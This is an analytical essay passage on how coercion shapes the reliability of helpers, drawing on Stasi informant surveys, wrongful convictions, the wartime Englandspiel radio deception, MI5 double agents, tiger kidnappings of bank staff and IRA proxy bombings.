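A larger problem is that Hempel's survey cannot separate the effect of a threat from that of the political opinions that made it necessary. Hempel had handlers rate each informant's public political behaviour at the time of recruitment, from completely negative to very positive. Pressure, personal advantage, social necessity and moral duty were all strongly related to that score, as one would expect, since an officer has no need to threaten a loyal party member. But a man who disliked the state might have been a poor informant however the Stasi had recruited him. The same officer also supplied both the political score and the work score.

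Occupation might matter as well. Pressure was a motive for 34.6 per cent of manual workers but only 11.8 per cent of senior staff, who probably had more to report and more practice in writing reports. But the overall link between occupation and motive was weak, so occupation can't explain much.

However, the motives overlapped: the shares in the table add up to about 232 per cent, so the average informant had more than two main motives, and a recruit who felt both fear and duty is counted in both rows. The overlap makes the rows more alike than they would be if each informant had only one motive. Hempel found that 41.1 per cent of informants still working partly out of pressure wanted to carry on without reservation, and he supposed that their other motives accounted for this.

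He ran no statistical tests on the link between recruitment motives and early performance, because he had not recorded the variables exactly enough and tests might give figures that only seemed meaningful. He presented that part of the results as probable tendencies, which was unusually careful for a dissertation whose conclusions suited the Ministry so well.

He did test the motives that informants had at the time of the survey. Those whose current motives included pressure performed significantly worse than average across the five qualities combined, with a test statistic of 15.85 against a significance threshold of 7.82. Self-interested motives were also linked to worse performance, but less strongly. This is his strongest evidence that fear and poor work go together, but it does not show which came first. Handlers may put more pressure on informants who already work badly, and that pressure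 may then become one of the informants' motives.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. One table shows that 3.6 per cent of the whole sample did poor work at the start, which is lower than the figures for both voluntary recruits (4.2 per cent) and involuntary ones (10.4 per cent). This is possible only if many people skipped the question. Elsewhere he writes that pressure and fear were the main motives for recruitment for 45.5 per cent, but his main list gives 23.4 per cent. He may have meant 45.5 per cent of those still working under pressure. These inconsistencies are a reason to rely on the large differences and ignore gaps of a few points.

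The most serious gap in the evidence is that the survey asked only current informants whether they wished to continue. It therefore missed anyone who had refused at the outset, fled to the West, confessed to the person they were spying on, or been dropped by the Stasi as useless. This makes the survey much better at measuring underperformance than at measuring how often informants left or told their targets.

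### Whether fear wears off

Hempel thought fear was an unstable motive that could develop in two ways. If the informant had some sympathy with socialism, he might come to see the work as worthwhile, and the fear would give way to conviction. If he had none, the fear might fade and the objections it had suppressed might return, and he might work worse or break off contact.

The survey offers some support for the first path. Informants with more than ten years of service cited social necessity and moral duty as current motives much more often than those with shorter service, and cited the other six motives less often. He attributed this to the political education that handlers gave their informants. But the same pattern would appear if the frightened informants had left and the believers had stayed.

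The share of informants who called their decision to join involuntary varied little by recruitment date. It was 10.6 per cent among those who joined before 1956, 11.3 per cent among those who joined between then and the building of the Berlin Wall in August 1961, and 10.0 per cent among those who joined later. The mix of recruitment motives also changed little with length of service. If people who felt forced had left much faster, they should be scarcer among the long-serving, so these figures are weak evidence against rapid leaving. The evidence is weak because the Stasi may have coerced a larger share of its recruits in the early 1950s and then lost many of them. Long-serving informants may also remember joining as more voluntary than it felt at the time.

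Fear probably did last for some informants. In a table of current motives, pressure appeared among 30.2 per cent of informants with moral doubts about the work, against 5.7 per cent of those without. Doubt could plausibly lead informants from underperforming to deliberately spoiling the work, because those who think it is wrong, unlike those who are merely lazy, have a reason to do so.

The survey also asked informants what strengthened their inner willingness to carry out tasks, on a scale from 0 to 7. Their handler's explanations scored highest, averaging 5.1. Reprimands and criticism averaged 2.8, and 31.1 per cent of informants scored them at zero. Reprimands are much milder than blackmail, and informants may have overpraised their handlers because they were answering to the handlers' employer. But the answers agree with the ratings, and with Hempel's conclusion for the Ministry that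 pressure and fear helped to get people to agree but then harmed the work, so handlers needed to replace them with political conviction.

The Stasi still had a reason to keep some frightened informants. One willing recruit wrote that he was useful because "reactionary circles" respected him and he got to hear a great deal. Most people with that kind of access disliked the state and would not volunteer. A reluctant informant inside a dissident group may be worth more than ten eager ones outside it. If so, poor average performance does not show that the Stasi was wrong, by its own standards, to threaten him.

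### Suspects who work off a charge

Police in democracies also rely on people who are afraid, mostly of prison. The records seldom show whether a suspect who works for leniency was coerced or paid. In a few well-studied areas, they do show that some informants made up information, a problem the Stasi survey barely covers.

The best-known count, *The Snitch System* (2004) by Northwestern University's Center on Wrongful Convictions, covers 111 people whom American courts had freed from death row since the 1970s. In 51 of these cases (45.9 per cent), the conviction had rested at least partly on a witness with an incentive to lie. This was the most common source of error, ahead of mistaken eyewitnesses.

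Nearly half of known wrongful capital convictions involved an informant, but this does not show that nearly half of what informants say is false, as is often assumed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 capital convictions were wrong, and prosecutors used an informant in 9 of those 20. If they used informants in 100 of the 1,000 trials, 9 per cent of the informant cases were wrong, against about 1 per cent of the rest. If they used informants in 450 trials, the error rate was 2 per cent with or without an informant, so informants made no difference. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often prosecutors use them, partly because so many of the deals are informal.

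The 51 cases also involved different kinds of witnesses. Some were jailhouse informants, prisoners who claim that a fellow inmate confessed to them. Others were suspects in the killing who wanted to direct suspicion elsewhere, and they would have had a reason to lie even if the police had never pressed them.

The share was smaller in a broader and more recent count by the National Registry of Exonerations, an American database covering all types of crime. In 2015 it found jailhouse informants in about 8 per cent of its cases, and most of the cases with these informants were murders. Murder cases often lack a surviving witness, which makes a reported confession valuable and gives prisoners something to trade. The two figures are compatible because the Registry's covers only one kind of informant and includes many crimes for which prosecutors rarely need one.

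Inventing a suspect's confession can be easy. In 1988 Leslie Vernon White, a veteran informant in the Los Angeles jails, demonstrated how he did it. Using a jail telephone and posing as an official, he collected enough detail about a murder case to claim convincingly that a suspect he had never met had confessed to him. A grand jury then investigated the county's use of jailhouse informants. White was closer to a paid helper than a coerced one, since he traded stories for better treatment, but someone terrified of a long sentence could have done the same.

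Experiments can establish what exoneration counts can't, because the experimenter knows which statements are true. Jessica Swanner and colleagues, in *Snitching, Lies and Computer Crashes* (2010), ran two studies with 332 students. A computer crashed during a task, and the experimenter pressed some of the students to sign a statement blaming their partner. In the second study the partner, who was working for the experimenters, had either admitted causing the crash or denied it. Offering the students an incentive to sign produced more signatures only when the partner had denied causing the crash, so it increased only the false statements.

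The result is clear, but the temptation was small. The students risked almost nothing, they were offered a benefit rather than threatened, and some may have believed that their partner had caused the crash. We can only infer whether fear of prison has the same effect, though a much stronger motive seems unlikely to make people more careful about the truth.

### Why fear can produce invention instead of refusal

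A gang that threatens a bank employee can see whether he brings the money and count it, but someone who threatens an informant often cannot tell whether the informant's statements are true. The informant can therefore pretend to cooperate and give false information, rather than obey or refuse.

The following illustration uses made-up numbers. Suppose that a suspect who knows nothing will suffer a loss L if he gives the police nothing. Inventing a story costs him c in conscience and effort. With probability q the police find out, and then he suffers F. He does better to invent when

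c + qF < L

If L is 100, c is 10 and F is 100, the informant invents information unless the chance of discovery is above 90 per cent. If F were 300, a 30 per cent chance would be enough to deter him. But the heavier the original threat, the less police can add to it as a penalty for lying. When they have already threatened a man with most of his remaining life in prison, F can hardly exceed L.

If a suspect under pressure to inform truthfully says he has nothing to offer, his handler will take it as refusal. He can't show that he is being honest, since a person who knows a lot and wants to protect his friends would say the same thing. So he has a strong reason to invent information, even if he would much rather cooperate honestly.

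How a threat affects the information police get depends on how many of the people they threaten know anything. Suppose police question 100 suspects, of whom 30 have real information, and detect half of all made-up statements. With no threat, 15 of the 30 talk and 8 of the other 70 make something up, so police believe 15 true statements and 4 false ones. Under a heavy threat, all 100 talk, and police believe 30 true statements and 35 false ones. They have twice as much true information, but more than half of what they believe is wrong.

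Better checking or better targeting would improve those proportions. If police threaten only people they already know were present at the crime, few will need to invent information. The Stasi could sometimes compare several informants' accounts of the same meeting, and a handler who met an informant regularly for years had many chances to catch him lying. That may be one reason why handlers rated only 11.5 per cent of the informants recruited under pressure poor on honesty. Alternatively, handlers may have been unable to check most of what they heard, in which case the figure includes only the informants who lied unconvincingly.

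Inventing a report also delays the threatened harm, possibly forever, and shifts some of it onto whoever the report names, whereas refusing brings the harm at once. But the informant has to remember his story and add to it, and each new report may contradict an earlier one. If the agency acts on a false report, the first sign of a problem may be the arrest of an innocent person, and an officer who still believes the report will see even that as a success.

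## Captured radio operators made to work for the enemy, 1940–1945

During the Second World War, German and British intelligence officers both made captured radio operators send messages home as though they were still free. The operators had usually parachuted in as spies or saboteurs and could expect execution. Because the captors wrote the messages, they didn't need to worry that the operators would invent reports. The operators also had little chance to run away or idle, but their own side was listening, so they could try to send a covert warning.

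From 1942 to 1944, the Germans ran an operation in the Netherlands against the Dutch section of the Special Operations Executive (SOE), a British organisation that sent agents into occupied Europe to arm resistance groups and commit sabotage. They called it the Englandspiel ("England game") or North Pole. Hermann Giskes, who ran it for the Abwehr, German military intelligence, described it in his memoir *London Calling North Pole*. An anonymous internet post, *Merry Christmas, Cyberanarchists* (1993), reproduces a long excerpt from it.

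### How Lauwers warned London

Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator, parachuted into the Netherlands with the saboteur Thijs Taconis in November 1941. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, a faulty switch in his set kept him from contacting London by radio until January. By then an Abwehr informer was working his way into Taconis's circle. The Germans arrested Lauwers in The Hague on 6 March 1942, and Taconis three days later.

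Lauwers gave up his code within hours, after he realised how much the Germans had learned about British codes from earlier arrests. SOE had told him that a captured operator could eventually agree to work for the enemy, as long as he left out his security check, a deliberate mistake that only he and London knew about. Lauwers was supposed to get a letter wrong at the sixteenth position or a multiple of it, and a message without the mistake would mean he was in enemy hands.

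Giskes promised Lauwers that if he cooperated, his colleague Taconis would be kept away from a German court that could have him executed. Lauwers agreed. He said after the war that an operator had a chance of surviving as long as his captors found him valuable. By cooperating, he was therefore helping to save himself and Taconis, and he was also following his British instructions.

Lauwers first sent three messages that he had coded before his arrest, which still contained his security check, a deliberate mistake. He then left the check out as a warning. TracesOfWar dates the first message without it to 19 March, while *Operation North Pole*, Time's 1953 review of Giskes's memoir, gives 15 March. According to the review, the Germans were ready to jam the signal at the first misplaced dot or dash. This could not stop his warning, because he gave it by sending their text without mistakes. The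 Germans knew that British operators used checks, so he told them that his was to misspell "stop" as "stip" or "step", and he included that false check in the messages he sent for them.

Staff at MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, which was handling SOE's radio traffic, noticed that Lauwers's security check was missing and told SOE. He had included it correctly in all 17 messages he sent while free. But Charles Blizard, the head of the Dutch section, attributed the omission to poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. SOE postponed sending an agent but went ahead with a drop of supplies.

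Lauwers took the postponement as a sign that London had understood his warning and was now deceiving the Germans. On the night of 27 March, SOE dropped an agent named Nol Baatsen into German hands, and Lauwers refused to send any more messages. Giskes promised again that the captured agents would live, and Lauwers went back to work, still thinking that London might be deceiving the Germans. This belief made him more useful to them, because he thought the messages were doing less harm than they were.

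### The other warnings

Lauwers said that he also worked the word "caught" into his transmissions. Operators used standard three-letter codes for routine matters, and he replaced one of these with "cau" and another with "ght". Sometimes he sent most of the word followed by the signal for a mistake. He hid another warning, "worked with Jerry", among the meaningless letters at the end of a message.

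This is Lauwers's own account, and he had strong reason to stress his resistance, since his messages had led to the capture of dozens of colleagues. But Giskes confirms part of it. In mid-May 1942, the head of the German radio unit told Giskes that Lauwers seemed to have added letters at the end of a transmission. The overseer at Lauwers's side said that he didn't know exactly what the letters were, but that they had no meaning. Giskes knew that any other answer could have put the overseer on trial for negligence. The threat of trial was meant to keep the overseer alert, but it also gave him a reason to hide a lapse.

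Han Jordaan, another SOE operator, gave up his code after his arrest in May but kept back his security check. When a German operator sent a message without the check, SOE treated the omission as carelessness instead of a warning and reminded Jordaan to include it. TracesOfWar reports that this more or less forced him to reveal the check to Giskes. Later messages then no longer carried the warning.

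That September, an agent named Jongelie told his interrogators that London would know the Germans had him unless it received the phrase "The express left on time" at eleven that morning. Giskes pretended to be convinced, but he thought he saw triumph in Jongelie's eyes and decided that the phrase was itself the warning. He told London instead that Jongelie had landed badly and was unconscious, and a few days later that he had died. Giskes never tested his guess. If he was right, the warning failed because he was suspicious enough to give up a radio link rather than risk the whole operation.

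### Kindness and control

Giskes and his staff wrote the messages, and a German radio man listened while the prisoner sent them. The prisoners got coffee and cigarettes. Jordaan had collapsed after his capture, but Giskes says that he recovered, came to trust his captors and agreed to operate his own set. The good treatment also affected the guards. Giskes found that Lauwers had "softened them up" and that the friendships had become dangerous.

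The interrogators relied on deception too. They told Baatsen that his own side in England had betrayed him, and he was so shocked that he volunteered a great deal of information. Johan de Haas, an agent they caught the following month, reacted the same way. A prisoner who thinks his own service has betrayed him has less reason to protect it, even if, like these two men, he has not changed his mind about the war.

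Giskes eventually solved the problem by no longer using the prisoners. He told London that Lauwers and Jordaan had found reserve operators, London approved them, and German police operators took over the keys. He places the change soon after the scare in May, but according to TracesOfWar, Lauwers transmitted until mid-November. For most agents captured later, Germans operated the sets from the start. At the operation's height, six Germans ran up to fourteen radio links.

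So the operation's success is weaker evidence about the reliability of coerced operators than it seems. The Germans needed the prisoners' codes and, at first, needed them to transmit, but for most of the operation Germans impersonated them. Lauwers and Jordaan, who did transmit under guard, both tried to warn London.

Impersonating an operator was risky, because an experienced listener can recognise an operator's touch on the key. SOE did not start recording its operators' styles until 1943. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had used a simpler form of impersonation in the First World War. According to the National Archives podcast transcript *MI5*, it kept writing to Germany in the name of Carl Muller, a spy the British had already shot, and spent the money sent to him on a car.

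### What the ignored warnings cost

An MP named Lewis told Parliament that the Germans had captured 54 agents and executed 47 of them at Mauthausen concentration camp. According to Hansard's *British Secret Service (Mr. H. M. G. Lauwers)*, Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, called the figures "substantially correct" but refused to blame Lauwers. Other counts put the dead at 50. Nearly all of the agents landed after Lauwers had first left out his security check. Giskes had kept Lauwers working by making promises, but most of the people those promises covered died.

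SOE kept sending people until May 1943, when the Royal Air Force stopped the flights because it was losing too many aircraft. On 31 August two prisoners, Pieter Dourlein and Johan Ubbink, escaped and eventually reached Switzerland, where they told Dutch diplomats what had happened. Giskes had a message sent to London claiming that the two men had gone over to the Germans. After they reached Britain, the authorities locked them up from 27 May to 20 June 1944. A minister said this was a precaution around the invasion of France, to make sure that their story was true (Hansard, 1953).

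Even someone who escapes and reports in person may have trouble being believed. Ab Homburg, an earlier SOE agent, sawed his way out of a German prison in 1941, and other agents in the Netherlands assumed that the Germans had let him go. They were wrong, but the suspicion was reasonable, since a staged escape is an obvious way to plant a spy.

### Why London did not listen

A few weeks before Lauwers's arrest, MI6's agent Willem van der Reyden left out his security check while transmitting for the Germans, and MI6 broke off contact. Such covert warnings could work, so it is unclear why SOE's Dutch section kept explaining them away.

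SOE dismissed missing security checks partly for technical reasons. TracesOfWar reports that many agents had weak transmitters, so messages often arrived garbled. A check that depended on one wrong letter was hard to verify, and staff sometimes did not decode the groups of letters that contained it. SOE also thought the checks were poor proof of identity. That was a fair doubt when a check was present, since the Germans might have forced it out of a prisoner, but it did not justify dismissing a missing one.

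SOE also investigated each missing check separately, and so ignored most of the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a free operator omits or garbles his check in one message out of ten, that a captured operator always does, and that London starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that the Germans have him. One missing check should raise the suspicion to about 53 per cent, two in a row to 92 per cent, and three to 99 per cent. A faulty transmitter could spoil several messages in a row, which would make repeated missing checks weaker evidence, but Lauwers had sent 17 correct checks out of 17 on the same set, so a fault was an unlikely explanation.

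Breaking contact would also have meant abandoning the operator if he was free. A less harmful option was for London to stay in radio contact but stop sending people. It did this briefly in March 1942 and then gave it up.

SOE mostly judged messages by their content, and Giskes took care to make it convincing. In the summer of 1942 London ordered Taconis, who was in prison, to blow up the aerials of the Kootwijk radio station. Giskes reported to London that the saboteurs had run into a minefield, and planted a newspaper story about the failed attack. London replied that Taconis would receive a decoration.

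Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes in London, later wrote that the Dutch messages worried him because they contained no coding errors, unlike those from frightened agents elsewhere. He says that he sent a deliberately garbled message that no ordinary agent could have deciphered, and received an answer. Marks reported his suspicions in January 1943, and a superior told him not to discuss them. Seventeen more agents landed between 18 January and 21 April. His account makes him look good, and he published it more than fifty years later. If it is right, London had a second kind of warning that did not depend on the prisoners' courage.

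Marks's story fits the view that SOE's leaders did not want to hear bad news, especially with MI6 as a rival. The economist Hugh Van Der Mandele suggests psychologists would see "tunnel vision" where others see stupidity. He adds that other SOE sections also missed signs that the Germans had taken control of their radios.

Another explanation is treachery. The Spectator (1953) wrote that the official Dutch inquiry had left the affair a mystery, with some suspicion of a traitor at SOE headquarters. Lewis told Parliament that the Foreign Office had destroyed papers that would have shown serious neglect. Others believed the British had knowingly sacrificed the agents to mislead the Germans about an invasion.

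Giskes's memoir is evidence against the theory that a traitor in SOE's Dutch section was helping the Germans. In spring 1942 he did not know about several agents whom SOE had already landed. Before a drop in late April he placed three anti-aircraft guns around the site because he expected the British to send bombs. A traitor in the section could have told him about the agents and that no bombs were coming. Giskes might have been protecting a source, but incompetence explains the same facts, and M. R. D. Foot, SOE's official historian, blamed incompetence together with good German police work. Anyone who argues that the British deliberately sacrificed the agents must also explain why they sent the Germans tons of explosives and thousands of guns.

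### Caroli and Schmidt

MI5 ran captured German spies in what became known as the Double-Cross System. The system's fame is weak evidence of how well coerced agents work, because some of its best-known agents were volunteers. The National Archives' *Berlin Sabotage School* records that Eddie Chapman, a burglar whom the Germans had trained, tried to contact the British authorities as soon as he landed. Juan Pujol, codenamed Garbo, had been deceiving the Germans on his own before MI5 took him on, according to The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations*.

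MI5 soon dropped two of four early recruits, Giraffe and Gander, because it had little use for them. Gander's radio could only transmit. A failure rate for the coerced agents would have to exclude such people. The other two recruits, Gösta Caroli and Wulf Schmidt, make a better comparison. They were friends who had trained together and parachuted into England in September 1940, and both faced the death penalty.

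Caroli agreed to work for MI5 in return for Schmidt's life. He later attempted suicide, and MI5 moved him to a guarded house in Hinxton, near Cambridge. josefjakobs.info, a website on wartime spies, reprints two accounts of what followed, one from his MI5 file and one from the diary of Guy Liddell, a senior MI5 officer. On 13 January 1941, while one of his two guards was away, Caroli attacked the other from behind with a rope, tied him up and put a pillow under his head. Caroli said he knew it was "a hanging job" but that he could not go on.

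Caroli rode off on the absent guard's motorcycle with a canvas canoe. He fell off near Pampisford and then gave himself up at Newmarket police station. Liddell wrote that Caroli could never use his transmitter again.

MI5 had recruited Caroli by threatening to execute him, but using him as an agent made that threat dangerous to carry out. The Germans knew that he had been in touch with Schmidt and with another agent, who was linked to a third. If they learned that the British had caught Caroli, they might suspect the other three as well. MI5 discussed telling the Germans that he was on the run, and kept him locked up until the end of the war.

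Schmidt, codenamed Tate, sent false reports to Germany until May 1945. Officers at Camp 020, MI5's interrogation centre, had questioned him harshly. The National Archives describes shouting, forced standing and perhaps lack of sleep, but the commandant, Robin Stephens, banned physical violence because he thought it counterproductive. MI5 also told Schmidt that Caroli had betrayed him, and he changed sides in anger. He became the system's longest-serving radio agent, and the Germans awarded him the Iron Cross. His report of an invented minefield south of Ireland led them to keep submarines away from an important convoy route.

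Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but both men had the same training and captors and faced much the same threat. Caroli was keeping a bargain he had made for a friend's sake, and his four months or so in British custody gave him time to regret it. Schmidt had a grievance against his old side, which seems to have turned him from a coerced helper into something closer to a persuaded one. He stayed in England after the war and lived there under a new name.

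MI5 also had an advantage over Giskes because Britain was reading German messages. It therefore had some idea of what the enemy knew, and could probably have noticed if one of its agents had got a warning through. Giskes had no comparable knowledge of what London knew, and he feared that any signal might be the last. He thought a single control group, landed without his knowledge to watch the drops, could have exposed everything.

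MI5 faced the same danger from any German spy it had missed. J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee that oversaw the double agents, later claimed that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 3)*, on the historical website coldspur, calls this belief "an article of faith".

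## Hostages, ransoms and protection money

Lauwers and Caroli worked for their captors for months, long enough to look for a way out. Criminals who use threats often need help for much less time. A gang robbing a bank may need its helper for a day, and kidnappers need a family to cooperate until it pays the ransom. Racketeers, however, need shopkeepers to keep paying for years.

### One day's work for a gang

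In a tiger kidnapping, a gang takes a hostage, or claims to have taken one, to make someone else commit a crime for it, usually theft from an employer. The name refers to how the gangs stalk their targets beforehand.

On the night of 19 December 2004, armed men went to the homes of two Northern Bank officials in Northern Ireland, Chris Ward and Kevin McMullan. They took McMullan's wife away to an unknown place and stayed with Ward's family. In the morning they told both men to go to work as normal at the bank's Belfast headquarters, and kept in touch with them by mobile phone all day.

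The demands grew as the day went on. Ward first carried £1 million out in a bag and handed it over at a bus stop, which was probably a test. After closing time the two men wheeled crates of banknotes to the loading bay, telling the security staff that they were moving rubbish, and loaded a van that came twice. In all, the gang took £26.5 million. The two men then set the alarms, locked up and drove back to Ward's house. The gang left at about nine, and Ward rang the police at eleven, as instructed. McMullan's wife, whom her captors had released in a forest, found her way to a house and raised the alarm at around the same time.

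The two men were out of the gang's sight for much of the 17 hours between leaving home and calling the police. They passed guards, colleagues and people in the street, but no warning reached the police. If either man had informed, he would have endangered his colleague's family as well as his own.

Ward's obedience later counted against him. Police arrested him in November 2005, and prosecutors charged him with robbery, relying partly on a suspicious-looking change to the work rota. At his trial in 2008, they accepted that managers had made the change by chance, and they offered no evidence. He complained that the police had detained him for longer than the gang had held his family. A coerced helper who does the job too smoothly can look like a paid one. Some paid insiders presumably also pose as victims, which would make coercion look more reliable than it is.

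Police learned of the 2009 Bank of Ireland theft too late to follow the money. According to Doyle, in *Banks pledge review of security*, the bank called them at least ten minutes after the employee had driven off with the cash, when he had almost reached the handover point less than two miles away. According to another account, police first learned of the theft when the employee went to a police station after the handover, and his partner and the other hostages freed themselves about an hour later. Police arrested seven people the next day and recovered at least €1.8 million.

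### When the police hear

The Irish cases suggest that employees stay silent until the money has gone, rather than until the hostage is safe. The Bank of Ireland employee went to the police while the gang still had his partner. The Irish Examiner's *Tiger-kidnappers escape with €130k* describes a raid on the bank's Coolock branch in which someone raised the alarm after the employee had abandoned the cash in a car, several hours before her husband got free. Once the money has gone, the helper has done what the gang asked, so informing no longer breaks the bargain, though it may still carry some risk.

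Hostages often raise the alarm too. The Irish Times' *Third kidnapping this year involving B of I staff* covers a raid in which a gang tied up a woman's husband and their two children, and she left about €300,000 in her car outside a sports club. Her six-year-old son got free first and raised the alarm. In The Irish Times' *€200,000 stolen as housemate of bank worker held hostage*, the housemate contacted the police as soon as his captors let him go. In the case covered by The Anglo-Celt's *Cavan resident found guilty of tiger kidnapping*, a trial witness pressed the panic button the moment the raiders left.

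Some coerced helpers raise the alarm earlier, usually through their employer. The Irish Times' *Hostage gang's attempt to rob bank foiled* reports that five armed men woke an Ulster Bank official and his partner at 6.30am and drove her away in the boot of a car. He went to work and told his manager, and the bank immediately told the police. He then did everything the gang asked, putting more than €100,000 in a bag, leaving it in his car on a side street, and letting a gang member drive the car away. The gang released his partner at noon, once it knew its man had the money. Armed officers had been watching that man, and they arrested him and recovered all the cash.

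To the gang, the Ulster Bank official had seemed as obedient as the two men in Belfast. His warning resembled the ones Lauwers tried to send London, except that somebody acted on his. Giving it was also much safer for him than open refusal, because the gang could not tell that he had done so. A principal who judges a helper's loyalty by whether the money arrives will not notice this kind of failure until the arrests.

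Irish banks and police had agreed a protocol that required banks to contact the police before any ransom left the building, which moved the decision from the employee whose family was in danger to a manager whose family was safe. But The Irish Examiner's *Ahern 'concerned' over delay in notifying gardaí about tiger raid* reports a Bank of Ireland case in which more than two hours seem to have passed before the bank told the police. The justice minister, Dermot Ahern, told parliament that the gangs would stop only when their attempts failed, according to the record of the debate (Oireachtas, 2009). His argument concerns bank employees as a group and offers little to one whose children are being held. In The Irish Times' *Minister criticised over stance on tiger raids*, the opposition senator Jerry Buttimer said that nobody with a gun to their children's heads at 6.15 in the morning would follow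 a protocol.

The Ulster Bank official did follow the protocol, and others may have too. Police sources in the Irish Examiner's *Detectives foil €300k tiger kidnap robbery* said they were able to make an arrest because a young woman whose boyfriend the gang had abducted did what she was supposed to do. But The Irish Times' *Man held over Dublin tiger robbery* attributes what seems to be the same arrest to passers-by, who saw her leave a bag of cash near a railway line and rang the police. The police had an interest in showing that the protocol worked, so this case is weak evidence for it.

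### How often it works

Nobody seems to have published a completion rate. Ireland did at least count incidents, and its justice minister gave parliament the figures twice (Oireachtas, 2010; Oireachtas, 2013).

| Year | Count given in May 2010 | Count given in November 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1 | 1 |
| 2006 | 2 | 4 |
| 2007 | 3 | 5 |
| 2008 | 1 | 2 |
| 2009 | 6 | 6 |
| 2010 | 2 (to May) | 8 |
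| 2011 | – | 7 |
| 2012 | – | 1 |
| 2013 | – | 2 (to November) |

The second answer gives 18 incidents for 2005 to 2009, while the first gave 13. The later figures cover only staff of companies that had signed up to the protocols, so a raid on a corner shop would not appear. Neither answer separates completed robberies from foiled ones. Charlie Flanagan, an opposition politician, said in 2009 that such kidnappings were happening almost once a week. That would be about fifty a year, but the official figure was six.

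The British figures are no easier to use. IFSEC Insider's *Eye of the tiger* (2008), a trade article presenting the views of the consultancy Control Risks, gives seven reported cases in the United Kingdom in 2001 and 20 in 2006. Yet The Irish Times' *Latest in string of similar 'tiger' robberies* gives 37 for Northern Ireland alone in one year, apparently 2003, and somewhere in the low forties for the next. The sources must be counting different things. A narrow definition might require the gang to take a hostage away, while a broad one might include any robbery in which the robbers threatened a family at home.

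Press reports also favour foiled raids, which make good publicity for the police, and spectacular completed ones, while a small theft that ended quietly may get little or no coverage. Still, two pieces of evidence suggest that gangs usually got at least as far as the handover. In the Irish Examiner's *Bank's early warning enabled speedy arrest of tiger suspects*, senior officers called the early arrest of nine suspects highly unusual and attributed it to the bank's immediate call. Convictions could also take many years. Brennan's *Jury convicts three men over €2.28m tiger kidnapping case in 2005* reports that a jury convicted three men of a €2.28 million robbery 13 years after it took place. The gang had held a security worker's wife and sons overnight.

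Some attempts also fail before the threatened person has had a chance to obey. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, describes an attempt in Dublin in October 2006 in which a relative heard a struggle and confronted the kidnappers, who fled. The same article describes three raids from the surrounding fortnight in which the gangs got their money. IFSEC Insider says gangs abandon many plans while still watching the target. Attempts that end this early provide no evidence about whether a threatened employee is reliable.

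### Why the employee obeys

The gang threatens someone the employee loves, while the employer bears most of the loss if the employee obeys. In the earlier comparison of obeying with reporting, the employee's own loss from doing the task is therefore close to zero. The employee also has good reason to think the danger will end that day, because a gang that has emptied the vault no longer needs the person who opened it.

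IFSEC Insider describes cases in which the gang made an employee explain the security arrangements and then raided the premises without him. Most of those raids failed, often because the raiders could not switch off the alarms or open the safes. The employees may have lied or been too frightened to give good directions, or the raiders may have made mistakes in following them. Threats were much more effective at making employees act than at getting accurate information from them, which fits the trouble police have with informants under pressure.

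Coerced helpers can be harmed even when they obey fully. IFSEC Insider reports that victims suffer panic attacks and agoraphobia, and that many either never go back to work or need long-term counselling. A gang might therefore be unable to use the same person twice, because he had left his job.

### Taking away the power to comply

There is no point in threatening an employee's family if he cannot open the vault. Banks have applied this idea in several ways, the simplest being two-person access, which means no employee can get at the cash alone. RANE points out that kidnappers would then have to run two operations at once or choose another target.

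The Belfast gang ran two operations at once, but even one hostage-taking can be enough, because the second keyholder is usually a colleague. Colleagues who were under no threat themselves opened the Dublin vaults in 2009. IFSEC Insider concludes that time locks and dual controls on the premises work less well against this crime than against others, since the gang can pick someone able to persuade colleagues to help. It favours having the second person somewhere else, with an agreed way for staff to signal duress. It also recommends that security guards report to their own company, so that a coerced site manager cannot order them to stand aside.

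A controller at a remote site has advantages over a colleague at the next desk. He can call the police without the coerced employee having to decide anything, and he has probably practised doing so. The employee can also give the gang a truthful excuse for any delay.

Such controls protect the family only if the gang knows about them in advance. A gang that wrongly believes an employee can open the vault will still take the family hostage, and the employee will be unable to do what it demands. Irish ministers refused to disclose the details of their protocols for security reasons. That makes sense for the police response, which works better as a surprise, but a bank has good reason to advertise that its staff cannot reach much cash.

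Limiting cash also makes the crime less worthwhile. According to The Jerusalem Post, Irish tiger kidnappings typically yielded less than €1 million even before the 2009 raid prompted changes. In late 2009 Ahern said that banks had agreed to further limits on access to cash. The official count fell from seven in 2011 to one in 2012, and The Irish Times' *Issues of the week* said in 2015 that such raids had become comparatively rare and banks had largely dealt with the lax practices behind them. The timing is consistent with the limits having worked, but arrests may have broken up the gangs responsible. Some gangs may also have moved on to businesses the protocols didn't cover, which the official figures would not show. IFSEC Insider had already reported criminals turning to fast-food chains and large shops.

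### Drivers forced to carry bombs

Tiger kidnapping grew out of a tactic of the Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland, which forced people to drive bombs to military targets while it held their families hostage. These drivers had to risk other people's lives, not just hand over someone else's money as a bank employee does, so their cases show what happens when obeying is morally much harder.

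In the early hours of 24 October 1990, the IRA sent three men to three bases after taking over the men's homes and holding their families at gunpoint.

The IRA chained Patrick Gillespie, a cook at an army base in Derry, to the seat of a van carrying 450 kg of explosives and made him drive it to the Coshquin checkpoint. When he arrived he tried to get out and warn the soldiers, but his captors had wired the bomb to go off if the door opened. He and five soldiers died. The IRA had previously forced him to deliver a bomb to his workplace, but it failed to explode.

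James McAvoy, 65, who ran a filling station that served police officers, drove a van to the Cloghoge checkpoint near Newry. One of the IRA men had whispered to him to leave by the window instead of the door. When he arrived, he climbed out of the window, and a soldier began shouting at him to move the van. The bomb in the van killed that soldier and injured 13 others. McAvoy survived with a broken leg.

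The third man drove a car to an army camp in Omagh. A faulty detonator kept most of the explosive from going off, and nobody died.

All three drivers reached their targets. What they did next depended on how much freedom they still had, and other cases suggest that drivers used that freedom to save lives. In November 1990 a man whose parents were hostages drove to a checkpoint in County Fermanagh and shouted a warning on arrival. In April 1993 the IRA sent two London taxi drivers towards Downing Street and New Scotland Yard. Both shouted warnings and abandoned their cars in time, and nobody was hurt. In 1974 loyalist gunmen, on the other side of the conflict, kidnapped an off-duty Irish policeman and sent him with a car bomb to attack a Catholic-owned pub in a village, but he left the car in an open field.

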